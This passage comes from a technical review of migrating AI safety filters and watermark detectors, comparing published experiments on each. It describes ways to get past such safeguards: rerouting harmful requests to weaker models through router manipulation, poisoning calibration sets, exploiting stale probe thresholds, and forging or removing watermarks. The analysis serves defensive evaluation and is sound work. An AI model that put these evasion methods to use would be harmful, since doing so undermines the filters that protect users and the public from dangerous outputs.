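The formula comes from counting inputs. If only one of the classifiers can be fooled on an input, an attack on an even mixture succeeds half the time. If a single alteration fools both, the attack always succeeds. Taking ½(*η*₁ + *η*₂) gives the right total for these two kinds of input. But it counts each input in *d* as a certain success, when the attacker has to choose one classifier to target and succeeds only half the time. The formula therefore subtracts ½*d*.

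Suppose the old filter's risk is 30% and the new one's is 20%. An even mixture has a risk of 17.5% if *d* is 15%, which is better than the new filter alone, but 22.5% if *d* is 5%, which is worse. A rollout rarely stays at an even split. With *d* at 15% and only 5% of traffic on the old filter, the risk is 19.75%, so the company gets a tenth of the improvement it would get from an even split.

Mixing never helps if one risk is more than twice the other, because *d* cannot exceed the smaller risk. If a company is replacing an old filter because of its weaknesses, the old filter's risk may well be more than twice the new one's. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large *d* is hard to achieve in practice because alterations that fool one classifier often fool others too.

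Mixing can still work if the designer trains the classifiers for it. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small classifiers to complement one another and ran each image through only one of them. The mixture classified 47.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42.0% for a single classifier. Old and new safety filters are not usually trained to complement each other.

Their theorem makes no assumptions about how the classifiers work, so it could apply to text filters as well as images. But it assumes the attacker gets only one draw per input. An attacker who can retry until the right classifier is drawn will eventually succeed on every input where at least one of the two can be fooled. In the example with *d* at 15%, that is between 30% and 35% of inputs, which is at least as bad as the old filter alone. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*,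 Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue on security grounds that designers should avoid randomness where they can, at least when attackers can inspect the defence. They also found that defences without randomness are easier to evaluate.

### Dividing the false positive budget among detectors

Watermark detection has the opposite trade-off, because the either-match rule gives every unmarked file several chances to match by accident. If twelve detectors each have a false positive rate of 0.1% and err independently, the combined rate is 1 − 0.999¹² = 1.19%. In a million unmarked images, that means about 11,900 false matches instead of the 1,000 expected from a single detector. Someone who submits 100 unrelated, unmarked images has a 70% chance of at least one false match, compared with 10% for a single detector.

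Independence makes little difference to the worst case. The probability that at least one detector errs is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), which is 1.2% here. If all twelve detectors err on exactly the same images, the combined rate stays at 0.1%.

A company that wants to keep the total at 0.1% can divide it by twelve and allow each detector about 0.0083%. This method, the Bonferroni correction, needs no assumption about how the detectors' scores relate to one another, but it makes each test stricter. *ByteMark* uses it for a detector that tries several tokenizers (the components that split text into units) because it doesn't know which one produced a text.

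How much this costs depends on the watermark. In one common design for text, the key labels half of the possible next words "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours them. If a share *g* of *n* word choices is green, the detector computes

*z* = (*g* − 0.5)√*n* / 0.5.

If word choices in unmarked text behave like independent coin flips, *z* roughly follows the standard normal distribution and exceeds 3.09 with probability 0.1%. Lowering that probability to 0.0083% requires a threshold of about 3.76.

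If marked text has a constant share of green words, its expected *z* grows with √*n*, so the length needed to reach a threshold grows with the square of that threshold. If marked text is 60% green, the expected score reaches 3.09 after about 240 word choices and 3.76 after about 355, which is 48% more. At those lengths, the detector finds half of the marked texts. To find 90%, the expected score must be about 1.28 above the threshold, and the higher threshold then requires 33% more text. These figures assume that scores vary as much for marked text as for unmarked text.

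| Versions | Combined rate at 0.1% each, if independent | Rate per detector for a 0.1% total | Threshold | Extra text to find 50% | Extra text to find 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 3.09 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.05% | 3.29 | 13% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 0.025% | 3.48 | 27% | 19% |
| 12 | 1.19% | 0.0083% | 3.76 | 48% | 33% |

A company cannot lengthen texts that people have already published, so it will miss more of the watermarks in them. Using twelve detectors instead of one lowers a 90% chance of detection to 73%, and a 50% chance to 25%.

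The shares can be unequal as long as they total no more than 0.1%. A company could give its newest detector 0.09% and split the remaining 0.01% among eleven older ones. The newest detector would then need only about 2% more text to find half of marked texts, but the older ones would need about 92% more. This split makes sense if most of the files people check are recent.

A detector that also searches for marked passages within a longer document has to divide its allowed false positive rate among those passages too. *TextSeal* (2026) applies the union bound across all the passages it tests, which keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an entirely human-written document below a fixed limit, however long the document is. Extra versions have a smaller relative effect in such a system. If it already tests 100 passages with one key, adding eleven more keys increases the length needed to detect half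 of the marked passages by about 26%, compared with 48% for a detector that tests only one passage.

Another approach is to give all versions a common mark. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves that the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys if the detector tries each one, and falls with the length of the text. The paper proposes using some of the words for a single detection mark and the rest to identify the source, which makes the bound independent of the number of keys. But if only half the words carry the common mark, a text must be twice as long to give the detector as much to work with. Under the table's assumptions, this is worthwhile only above about 160 keys. A common mark also loses key separation, because anyone who learns its key can imitate the detection mark of every version.

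### Checking that the rates are real

The correction works only if each detector's stated false positive rate is right. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains how it can be wrong for a particular key. Unmarked text is half green on average across all keys, but one key may happen to favour common phrases and make ordinary text 50.5% green. In the formula above, that bias adds 0.3 to the expected *z* after 1,000 word choices. After 10,000, it adds 1.0, which raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to about 1.8%. To avoid this, the paper tests 50 candidate keys on 100 unmarked texts each and picks the key whose results fit the theory best. In a mixed deployment, every old key may have its own bias, and a company cannot change the key for texts it has already marked.

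The correction can also be stricter than necessary. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) searches for marks in many sections of a DNA sequence. Because the results for different sections are positively correlated, the actual false positive rates were 5.4 and 9.5 times below the target for the two models tested, and the detector missed some marks unnecessarily. Detectors for different watermark versions may or may not be correlated in this way. *ByteMark* describes an alternative that accounts for any correlation by treating the highest score as a single score and setting its threshold from unmarked examples.

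Very low false-match rates are hard to confirm by testing. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of marking tools for images, audio and video, a tester who sees no false matches still needs 3,688 independent sources to show that the rate is below 0.1%. By the same calculation, showing a rate below 0.0083% takes about 44,000 sources. A company with twelve detectors can avoid most of this work by testing their combined decision directly. If none of the detectors finds a match in 3,688 independent unmarked sources, the company has shown that the combined rate is below 0.1%.

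The benchmark also accepts a mathematical argument that false matches are rare for watermarks that carry a known string of bits. The detector requires so many correct bits that random ones would match less than once in a million tries, so twelve such tests would together produce a false match less than 0.0012% of the time. The argument assumes that the bits a detector reads from an unmarked file behave like independent coin flips, but Gowal and colleagues cite evidence that they usually don't.

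### Calibrated p-values and abstention

For this reason, Gowal and colleagues set their decision rule from examples instead of assuming a distribution. A p-value, as *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it for watermarks, is the probability that an image without this key's mark would score higher than the image under test. Gowal and colleagues estimate p-values with a calibration set of *n* unmarked images and another of *n* marked ones. For a new image, they compute

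- *p*₀ = (1 + number of unmarked calibration images that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)
- *p*₁ = (1 + number of marked calibration images that score no higher) / (*n* + 1)

A small *p*₀ means the score is unusually high for an unmarked image, and a small *p*₁ means it is unusually low for a marked one. If a new unmarked image comes from the same population as the unmarked calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. The probability that *p*₀ is at most *α* is therefore no more than *α*, whatever the distribution of the scores. The same holds for *p*₁ and marked images.

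A verifier can use the two values together, reporting a mark if only *p*₀ is at most *α*, reporting no mark if only *p*₁ is, and abstaining otherwise. This limits both kinds of error. The verifier rarely abstains when marked and unmarked images have very different scores, but heavy editing brings the scores closer together and leads to more abstentions.

Dividing the limit among several versions requires larger calibration sets. With *n* unmarked images, the smallest possible *p*₀ is 1/(*n* + 1), so a detector with a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 images before it can report any mark. If twelve detectors split that limit equally, each needs at least 11,999, but all twelve can use the same images because the union bound doesn't require independence. If the company calibrates the highest of the twelve scores instead, 999 images are enough, but it must first put the scores on a common scale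 so that one version doesn't dominate.

The verifier does not need to divide the limit for *p*₁ by the number of versions. If it reports "no mark" only when every version's *p*₁ is at most *α*, it can wrongly clear a marked image only if the test for that image's own version fails, which happens with probability at most *α*. But abstentions can add up across versions, so if each of twelve tests abstains on 1% of unmarked images, the verifier may fail to clear as many as 12% of them.

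Gowal and colleagues can update the calibration sets without changing the detector, which is useful when the images people submit change over time. They can also include several edited copies of each calibration image to make the rule more robust. Including these copies raises the guaranteed limit on false positives from *α* to 2*α*, though they never observed such an increase in practice. For marks that carry a string of bits, they suggest abstaining if the tests accept more than one possible string, which is often a sign of tampering.

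### Forgery and removal under the either-match rule

None of these guarantees covers forged images, because calibration only controls how often ordinary unmarked images match by accident, and a forger doesn't choose images at random.

Let *F*ⱼ be the probability that a forger's best attempt passes the detector for version *j*. Under the either-match rule, the forger can choose which version to imitate, and so succeeds with probability at least the largest *F*ⱼ. If forgeries of the old mark succeed 60% of the time and forgeries of the new mark 1% of the time, the forger succeeds at least 60% of the time. Adding the new detector cannot lower this figure, because it can only make the verifier accept more files.

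The new detector does equally little against the removal of old marks. If it has its own key, it usually reports a match on an image that carries only the old mark about as often as on an unmarked image. Suppose an attacker edits an old image so that the old detector finds the mark only 10% of the time. Adding a new detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises the chance of a match to at most 10.1%, and the increase comes from accidental matches rather than from detecting the old mark. If the company makes the old detector stricter to keep the total false positive rate constant, the chance of finding the old mark falls below 10%.

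## Experiments on safety filters and on routers between models

There appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker adapts to an old and a new safety filter that are in service together. The setup for such an experiment exists, since Cisco typically keeps a production version and a shadow version of its filters running at all times, according to Swanda and colleagues. The available evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested whether a requester can influence which of two models answers, whether an old filter still works after the model changes, and how much harder a new generation of filters is to beat than the last.

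*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) comes closest to a side-by-side test. In its method, a second classifier, the canary, scores the same requests as the deployed one, and sustained disagreement between them triggers an alert. Canaries from the deployed classifier's own model family worked as well as canaries from other families, so a previous version of a filter might also work as the canary. Attacks on the deployed classifier changed the canary's output in only one of the 23 cases where the canary had first classified the prompt as unsafe. The method doesn't cover every attacker who knows about the canary, and the canary's output doesn't affect whether a request passes.

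### Routers that send harmful requests to the weaker model

Some services save money by using a router to send easy requests to a cheap, weak model and hard ones to an expensive, strong model. The router is often a classifier that estimates, from the text of the request, how likely the strong model is to give the better answer. If the weak model also has weaker safeguards, the setup resembles running an old and a new filter side by side. The requester writes the text that the router classifies, and so can influence which model answers.

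In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested three open-source routers and two commercial ones from Amazon's Bedrock platform. The open-source routers were trained on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The tests included 50 harmful requests and 50 simple sums.

| Router | Simple sums sent to the strong model | Harmful requests sent to the strong model |
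|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 4% |
| BERT | 98% | 8% |
| Causal LLM | 100% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 70% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 64% | 10% |

Two of the open-source routers sent almost all the sums to the strong model, although the weak one could have handled them, and almost all the harmful requests to the weak model. Kassem and colleagues used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B as the weak one. GPT-4o refused every harmful request that came without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards), while Mistral-7B answered them all. With the matrix factorisation router, about 96% of such requests would therefore get an answer, compared with none if GPT-4o handled everything and half if a coin toss chose the model. The commercial routers choose between other models, whose safeguards the study didn't measure, so the routing figures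 alone don't show how many harmful requests would get an answer.

These requesters did nothing to influence the router, so its mistakes are not downgrade attacks in the sense used here. The training data may have caused them, since 45 of 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model closely resembled examples in that data. But requesters can also influence such routers. When Kassem and colleagues added a few words associated with mathematics or programming to requests on other subjects, the routing changed 98% of the time on average.

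The sample of harmful requests was small. If a router sends 5 of 50 to the strong model, the true share for similar requests could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. The models are also old now, and no attacker adapted to the routers.

### Deliberate rerouting and a defence

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when someone does adapt. It used four open-source routers, three of them of the same types as above, to choose between Mixtral-8x7B, another weak model, and GPT-4o. The 250 test prompts consisted of 50 harmful questions in five forms each. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and Mixtral alone to 76%.

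Zhang and colleagues set each router's threshold so that about half the prompts went to each model. With the routers, between 40.4% and 45.2% of prompts received harmful answers, about the same as the 43.2% expected from a random half-and-half split. The researchers then added automatically optimised text to the prompts to make the router choose the weak model. The most effective text for each router raised the rate of harmful answers from 42.8% to 73.4% on the matrix factorisation router, and to between 50.8% and 58.9% on the other three.

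The strongest attack on the matrix factorisation router relied on seeing the router's scores, but attackers with no access to the router still reached 63.7%. Some attacks backfired. One that used full knowledge of the causal LLM router slightly reduced harmful answers, probably because strange text makes a request look complicated, so the router sends it to the strong model.

Rerouting alone can't do more damage than sending every request to the weak model, and the worst result, 73.4%, was close to that model's 76%. In a mixed deployment, the weakest filter still in service limits the damage from rerouting in the same way, so strengthening or retiring that filter helps even if attackers can fool the router.

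The even split makes these routers look safer than they might be in use, because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using the harmful prompts. The matrix factorisation router estimates the probability that the strong model would do better. Its median estimate was 0.10 for the harmful prompts, but between 0.16 and 0.26 for three sets of ordinary questions. A threshold that splits ordinary traffic evenly would therefore send more than half of the harmful prompts to the weak model before any attack, which fits the lopsided result Kassem and colleagues found.

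As a defence, Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a detector that screens requests before they reach the router. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones, classifies each pair as the same kind or different, and takes the majority result. It detected nearly all the manipulated requests, taking about nine milliseconds for each request it screened. On genuinely difficult requests, which are the easiest to mistake for manipulated ones, it was right 96% of the time.

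Letting the four routers vote on the choice of model gave almost no protection. The attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because text that fooled one router usually fooled the others.

RerouteGuard's near-perfect results come from tests in which the added text pushed simple questions towards the strong model to run up costs, so they don't show that it would catch text that pushes harmful questions towards the weak one. Attackers who fully knew the router and also optimised against RerouteGuard still rerouted 26–32% of requests, which may be enough for someone who can keep trying. Attackers who saw only the scores of the router and the detector failed completely.

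### An old filter on an updated model

A filter can also become outdated when the model changes. Some filters read embeddings or activations, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Such a filter learns to recognize harmful text from one version's numbers, but the next version may compute different numbers for the same text.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied this with a simple classifier trained to recognise toxic comments from embeddings. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has a ROC-AUC of 100%, and random scores give 50%. ROC-AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks comments, so it doesn't involve a threshold.

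The classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50% after what Sahoo and colleagues describe as a 2% shift in the embeddings. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Random changes to an embedding can push its score far onto the wrong side of the boundary, and the classifier's confidence increases with distance from the boundary. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

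The drift was simulated. Sahoo and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings instead of updating a model, and they list the size of real drift among the things they don't know. The shift was also much larger than 2% by their own formula. An embedding in the study has length 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions, so the typical length of the whole shift is

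0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6,

which turns the embedding by about 30 degrees. The classifier lost little accuracy with half that much noise. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when every embedding moves in the same direction. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes all the scores by nearly the same amount and should leave their ranking almost intact.

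In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. They then replaced each model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 tests on 16 public model updates, ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. But the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

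An update can move all the scores up or down together. The probe then still ranks requests well, but the old threshold is in the wrong place. If the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, a 1% threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless requests then exceed it. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the scores predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons.

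An attacker could exploit the case in which the scores fell. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. An attacker who could choose between the two versions would do better to target the newer one, because the probe was set up for the older one. On the newer version, 63.5% of those prompts would get past the probe, compared with 26.2% on the older version.

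Eight of the ten increases in false positives occurred in one group of nine tests, most of which replaced a raw model with its chat version. In the other group, where most models already had chat training, the threshold failed in three of nine tests. The groups also differed in how the probe read the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts needs no new labels, and it returned the false positive rate to within 2% of its target in the nine tests where Shire and Kim reported the result. Detection doesn't necessarily return to its old level, because the reset only controls false positives. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate lies near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaces ten of them with very high-scoring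 harmful prompts can push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt, and in the tests the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim did not study attackers who adapt to the defences.

### Two generations of Anthropic's filter

The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), learned from artificial examples written to follow a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may discuss. Developers can change the rules and retrain when a new threat appears. According to Anthropic, this generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation.

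Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared their own version of that filter with three successors. They offered outsiders up to $35,000 to find a single method of getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

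| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
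| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By these figures, an attacker who could still reach the previous generation would find a high-risk vulnerability about 3.7 times as often per attempt as one who faced the final system. That ratio is uncertain because only one vulnerability was found in the final system. If the two systems were equally strong, the final one would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no stronger than the previous generation, they would have so few only about 4.5% of the time. The evidence that the newer designs are better is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the improvement.

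Each system also faced its own round of attacks. The previous generation protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions after the first two rounds and changed the rewards. They argue that the change of model matters little when comparing the first two systems, because earlier work found that a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on the strength of its classifier.

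The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's announcement gives a drop of 87%, from the original filter's refusal rate of 0.38% to 0.05%. But the previous-generation version in this comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate systems. Its clearest advantage is that it needs less than a twenty-fifth of the previous generation's computation.

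Cunningham and colleagues also tested combinations of checks on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. Averaging the scores of a probe and a classifier blocked more attacks than using either alone. Averaging the scores of two similar classifiers, which were more closely correlated, helped much less. An old filter is therefore likely to add more protection under the both-pass rule if it works differently from the new one.

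### Whether attackers can target the cheap first stage

In the final system, the probe reads the model's activations as it answers and adds almost no computation. During a month of real traffic, it passed only about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low avoids the classifier, which takes more computation to run. For exchanges that do reach the second stage, the probe contributes 55% of the final score and the classifier 45%. A high enough probe score can therefore lead to a refusal even if the classifier's score is lower, but a low probe score can help an attack succeed.

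The developers reply that the first stage can flag exchanges liberally, because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal, so a false alarm only adds some computation. In the earlier two-stage system, they set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities in that system at almost exactly the same rate as in the single classifier.

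The probe uses little compute, yet on the recorded attacks it did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool because attackers can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activations.

The recorded attacks are weak support for this, because their creators weren't trying to fool this probe. The live attacks on the final system are better evidence, with one high-risk vulnerability found in more than 1,700 hours. However, they tested the whole system, so they don't show how well the first stage works alone. The live programme may also have missed some weaknesses in the earlier two-stage system. None of its participants found a single method that got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, but experts outside the programme found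 jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues describe as universal, using considerable effort and automated tools.

A probe also depends on the model whose activations it reads. If a company updated the model but kept the old probe and threshold, and the scores fell as Shire and Kim measured for Mistral, fewer harmful exchanges would reach the second classifier. Upgrading that classifier would not fix this, because it checks only the exchanges that the probe flags.

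## Experiments with several watermarks or keys at once

Every answer a model marks with the same secret key gives forgers more material to learn from. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of forgery depends on the number of marked answers. Their attackers trained a second model on these answers, then tried to use it to generate harmful text with the same watermark. An attempt succeeded if the text was harmful and the detector accepted it. With 100 marked answers or fewer, at most 9% of attempts succeeded. With 10,000, the rate was 79% for an attacker who had the provider's own model and 63% for one who used a smaller model.

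A provider can therefore change its key before outsiders have collected enough samples. It may also need a new key if the old one leaks, or a new scheme if a better one appears. But Aremu and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many samples to allow per key, and that the provider must keep checking for every past key. A service that produced a million texts a day and changed its key every 500 texts would have 2,000 more keys to check for each day.

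### Several keys in use at the same time

A provider can instead keep several keys in use and pick one at random for each answer. Pang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024), using Llama-2-7B, an older language model. Their forger learned from 2.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's output and succeeded 91% of the time with one key, 13% with three, and almost never with more than seven. The detector used the either-match rule, with its threshold set to keep the false positive rate below 0.1%.

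The watermark became easier to remove as the number of keys rose. Attempts to get unmarked text from the same model succeeded 36.2% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with more than seven. Each key makes the model favour different words, and an attacker who compares many answers to the same request can largely cancel out these preferences. Pang and colleagues found it hard to choose a number of keys that protects against both attacks, and they recommend limiting how many requests each user can send.

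The removal attack depends on getting answers under several keys in the same period. An attacker can do this during a staged rollout, but not if the provider switches off the old encoder as soon as the new one starts. Two keys would probably help the attacker less than three would.

*Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of extra keys for image watermarks depends on the scheme. Some schemes add nearly the same pattern to every picture, so someone with enough marked pictures can estimate the pattern and remove it. Tree-Ring, one such scheme, hides a ring in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The detector's ROC-AUC fell below 20% when all 5,000 of the attacker's pictures carried one pattern, but stayed above 70% when three patterns were mixed together.

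Mixing patterns also protected an older scheme, DwtDctSvd, but only when the attacker had the unmarked original of each picture. When the attacker had no originals and the collection contained more than four patterns, the detector read fewer than 10% of the watermark's bits correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the detector must have inverted most bits. Yang and colleagues could not explain this, and they describe multiple keys as a temporary workaround.

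Schemes that adapt the pattern to each picture did much better. In four out of five, the detector still read more than 95% of the bits after an attack based on 5,000 pictures, even without mixing keys. A provider with a fixed-pattern watermark may therefore benefit more from changing schemes than from adding keys.

### Accepting a match with exactly one key

Aremu and colleagues also pick a key at random for each answer, but instead of using the either-match rule, their verifier accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key's detector finds a match. A forger who has learned from a mixture of keys tends to imitate several of them at once, so more than one detector matches and the verifier rejects the forgery.

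The results below are for one text watermark, with a 13-billion-parameter model as the provider's model.

| Keys | Successful forgeries, either-match rule | Successful forgeries, exactly one match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% |

When a forger fine-tuned a model on marked text, using four keys reduced the forger's success rate from 82% to 54% under the either-match rule and to 6% under the new rule. Rotating among four watermarking schemes as well as their keys limited forgery to 9% on the same set of harmful requests, compared with 15–26% when all four keys belonged to one scheme. A verifier with four keys missed only 3% of genuine texts.

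Aremu and colleagues also prove a limit on the forger's success. If each of *r* detectors matches a forgery independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of exactly one match is

*rp*(1 − *p*)ʳ⁻¹ ≤ (1 − 1/*r*)ʳ⁻¹.

The limit on the forger's success rate is 50% with two keys and 42% with four, and it stays above about 37% no matter how many keys are added. This is weak protection on its own, but it holds however many samples the forger has collected. A good imitation succeeds much less often than the limit allows. If it matches each of four keys with probability 80%, it matches exactly one only 2.6% of the time.

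The proof doesn't cover an attacker who can sort samples by key. When Aremu and colleagues gave attackers samples labelled by key, forgery against four keys succeeded up to 65% of the time. Attackers who had to group the samples without labels reached 62% against one scheme and 45% against another.

A migration can reveal the labels, because the date of a text often shows which key marked it. A forger can then learn the old key from old texts alone and produce a forgery that matches only that key, which the rule accepts. Aremu and colleagues suspect that their labelled attack stopped improving at 65% because some samples were still in the wrong group. Sorting by date would cause fewer such mistakes if the changeover was abrupt. The rule therefore suits a permanent pool of keys better than keys that replace one another.

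In a preliminary test on Tree-Ring images, using the rule with four keys cut the success rate of Yang and colleagues' forgery method from 100% to 2%. Extra keys can't stop other forgery methods that need only one marked image, because that image carries only one key and the forger therefore never mixes keys.

### Old and new marks in the same content

A provider could also put both the old and the new mark in everything it produces during the changeover. This works only if the second mark leaves the first one readable. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) tested eight image watermarks as the first mark and six as the second. All eight were vulnerable to at least one second mark, though to very different degrees.

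The table shows what remained of the first mark on ordinary photographs after an automated attack guessed the watermarking method and chose the second mark based on that guess. Two of the methods carry no message, so they have no bits to read.

| First mark | Images in which it was still detected | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 2.9% | 51% |
| Stable Signature | 3.9% | 54% |
| Video Seal | 4.6% | 52% |
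| StegaStamp | 22.2% | 59% |
| Tree-Ring | 28.0% | no message |
| ZoDiac | 46.4% | no message |
| WAM | 86.2% | 71% |
| RoSteALS | 99.2% | 75% |

The detectors had a false positive rate of 1%, so a stricter threshold could lower the detection figures further. RoSteALS and WAM usually remained detectable but lost their messages, because error correction in such schemes typically needs at least 90% of the bits to be correct. When the two methods differed, about 99% of the second mark's bits were correct.

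RoSteALS survived the addition of a second watermark better than any other method in the table, but in the 2024 tests by Yang and colleagues, removal left only 24% of its bits correct. Resistance to one kind of removal is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another.

The most damaging second watermark was usually one made by the same method as the first, even with a different key and message. Most pairs of different methods interfered little. This is a problem for a provider that wants to change only its key, because its old and new watermarks would use the same method.

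Research at Adobe supports the more optimistic half of this finding. In *Signpost Watermarking*, Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026) applied pairs of different methods to the same undistorted images and measured how many bits of the first mark remained readable. In the tests by Bulychev and colleagues, a second Pixel Seal mark had wiped out the first, but here Pixel Seal kept at least 99.8% of its bits under every other method. InvisMark, however, fell from 95% to 90% under one method, and TrustMark-P lost 27 percentage points under another, ending at 72%.

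Agarwal and colleagues then trained a watermark specifically to share an image with other watermarks. This "signpost" carries 32 bits that identify which detector to use, so the verifier doesn't have to try them all. Training penalises the encoder if the signpost becomes unreadable after another watermark is added on top. The trained signpost kept at least 99% of its bits under the four methods used in training, and adding it on top of them reduced their accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

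The signpost's accuracy fell to 87% under a fifth method that was not used in training. A signpost trained alongside current watermarks may therefore not coexist with later versions. If the verifier ran only the detector that the signpost indicates, an overwritten signpost could also allow removal by downgrade, as an edited date can.

How well a watermark survives the addition of others can also depend on the generating model. *Signpost Watermarking* adds its marks to finished images, but *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) trains a watermark into the image generator. Adding other marks on top reduced this watermark's bit accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in one generator and by 7 to 8 points in another. A provider would therefore need to repeat its coexistence tests for each model it releases.

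Text has less room for two watermarks because both must work through the choice of words. *Lost in Overlap* (2024) found that adding a second watermark over the first makes both harder to detect. In its tests, another model added the second watermark while paraphrasing the text, translating it into another language and back, or filling in missing words.

An encoder that adds all the marks as it writes can avoid some of this conflict. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) describes an encoder that applies a watermark repeatedly, with an independent key each time, which makes the combined signal easier to detect. The paper favours weaker individual layers, which suits a detector that holds all the keys, but a detector with only the old key would have a single weak layer to detect. Content with two deliberate marks would also fail the exactly-one rule, unless the verifier knew which pairs of keys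 to expect.

### Adding a detector that needs no watermark

Changing keys or layering watermarks does little for text that barely holds a watermark. Text holds a watermark poorly when the model has few equally good words to choose from, as it does when answering "Where is Mount Whitney?" but not when writing a poem. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) therefore combines watermark detectors with classifiers that look for other signs of machine writing.

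They ranked prompts by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's answers are. On the 20% of prompts with the lowest entropy, watermark detection alone was 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to over 95% when a simple statistical formula (logistic regression) combined the watermark score with the score from a classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model.

The conditions were favourable in that the classifier had trained on unmarked answers from the model it needed to recognise, along with answers from people and another model. A provider has plenty of its own models' output to train on, but it would probably have to retrain the classifier when the model changed. The experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters each and answers of up to 250 tokens. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the 95% figure doesn't show how many marked texts the combination would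 find at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Because the classifier needs no key, it could help during a migration with texts whose old mark has become faint, or with output from a model that does not yet use the watermark. It is less useful against forgery. In one design that Bahri and Wieting tested, the watermark detector runs first because it needs less computation, and the classifier examines only the texts in which the detector finds no match. A positive result from either is enough to flag a text. This design can recover texts that the detector misses, but if the detector accepts a forged mark, the classifier never examines that text.

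The formula that weighs both scores could do better against forgery, since a low classifier score would count against a forged mark. But the gain on low-entropy prompts was measured on ordinary answers, so it doesn't show how the formula would perform against forgers.

### Stronger against forgery, weaker against removal

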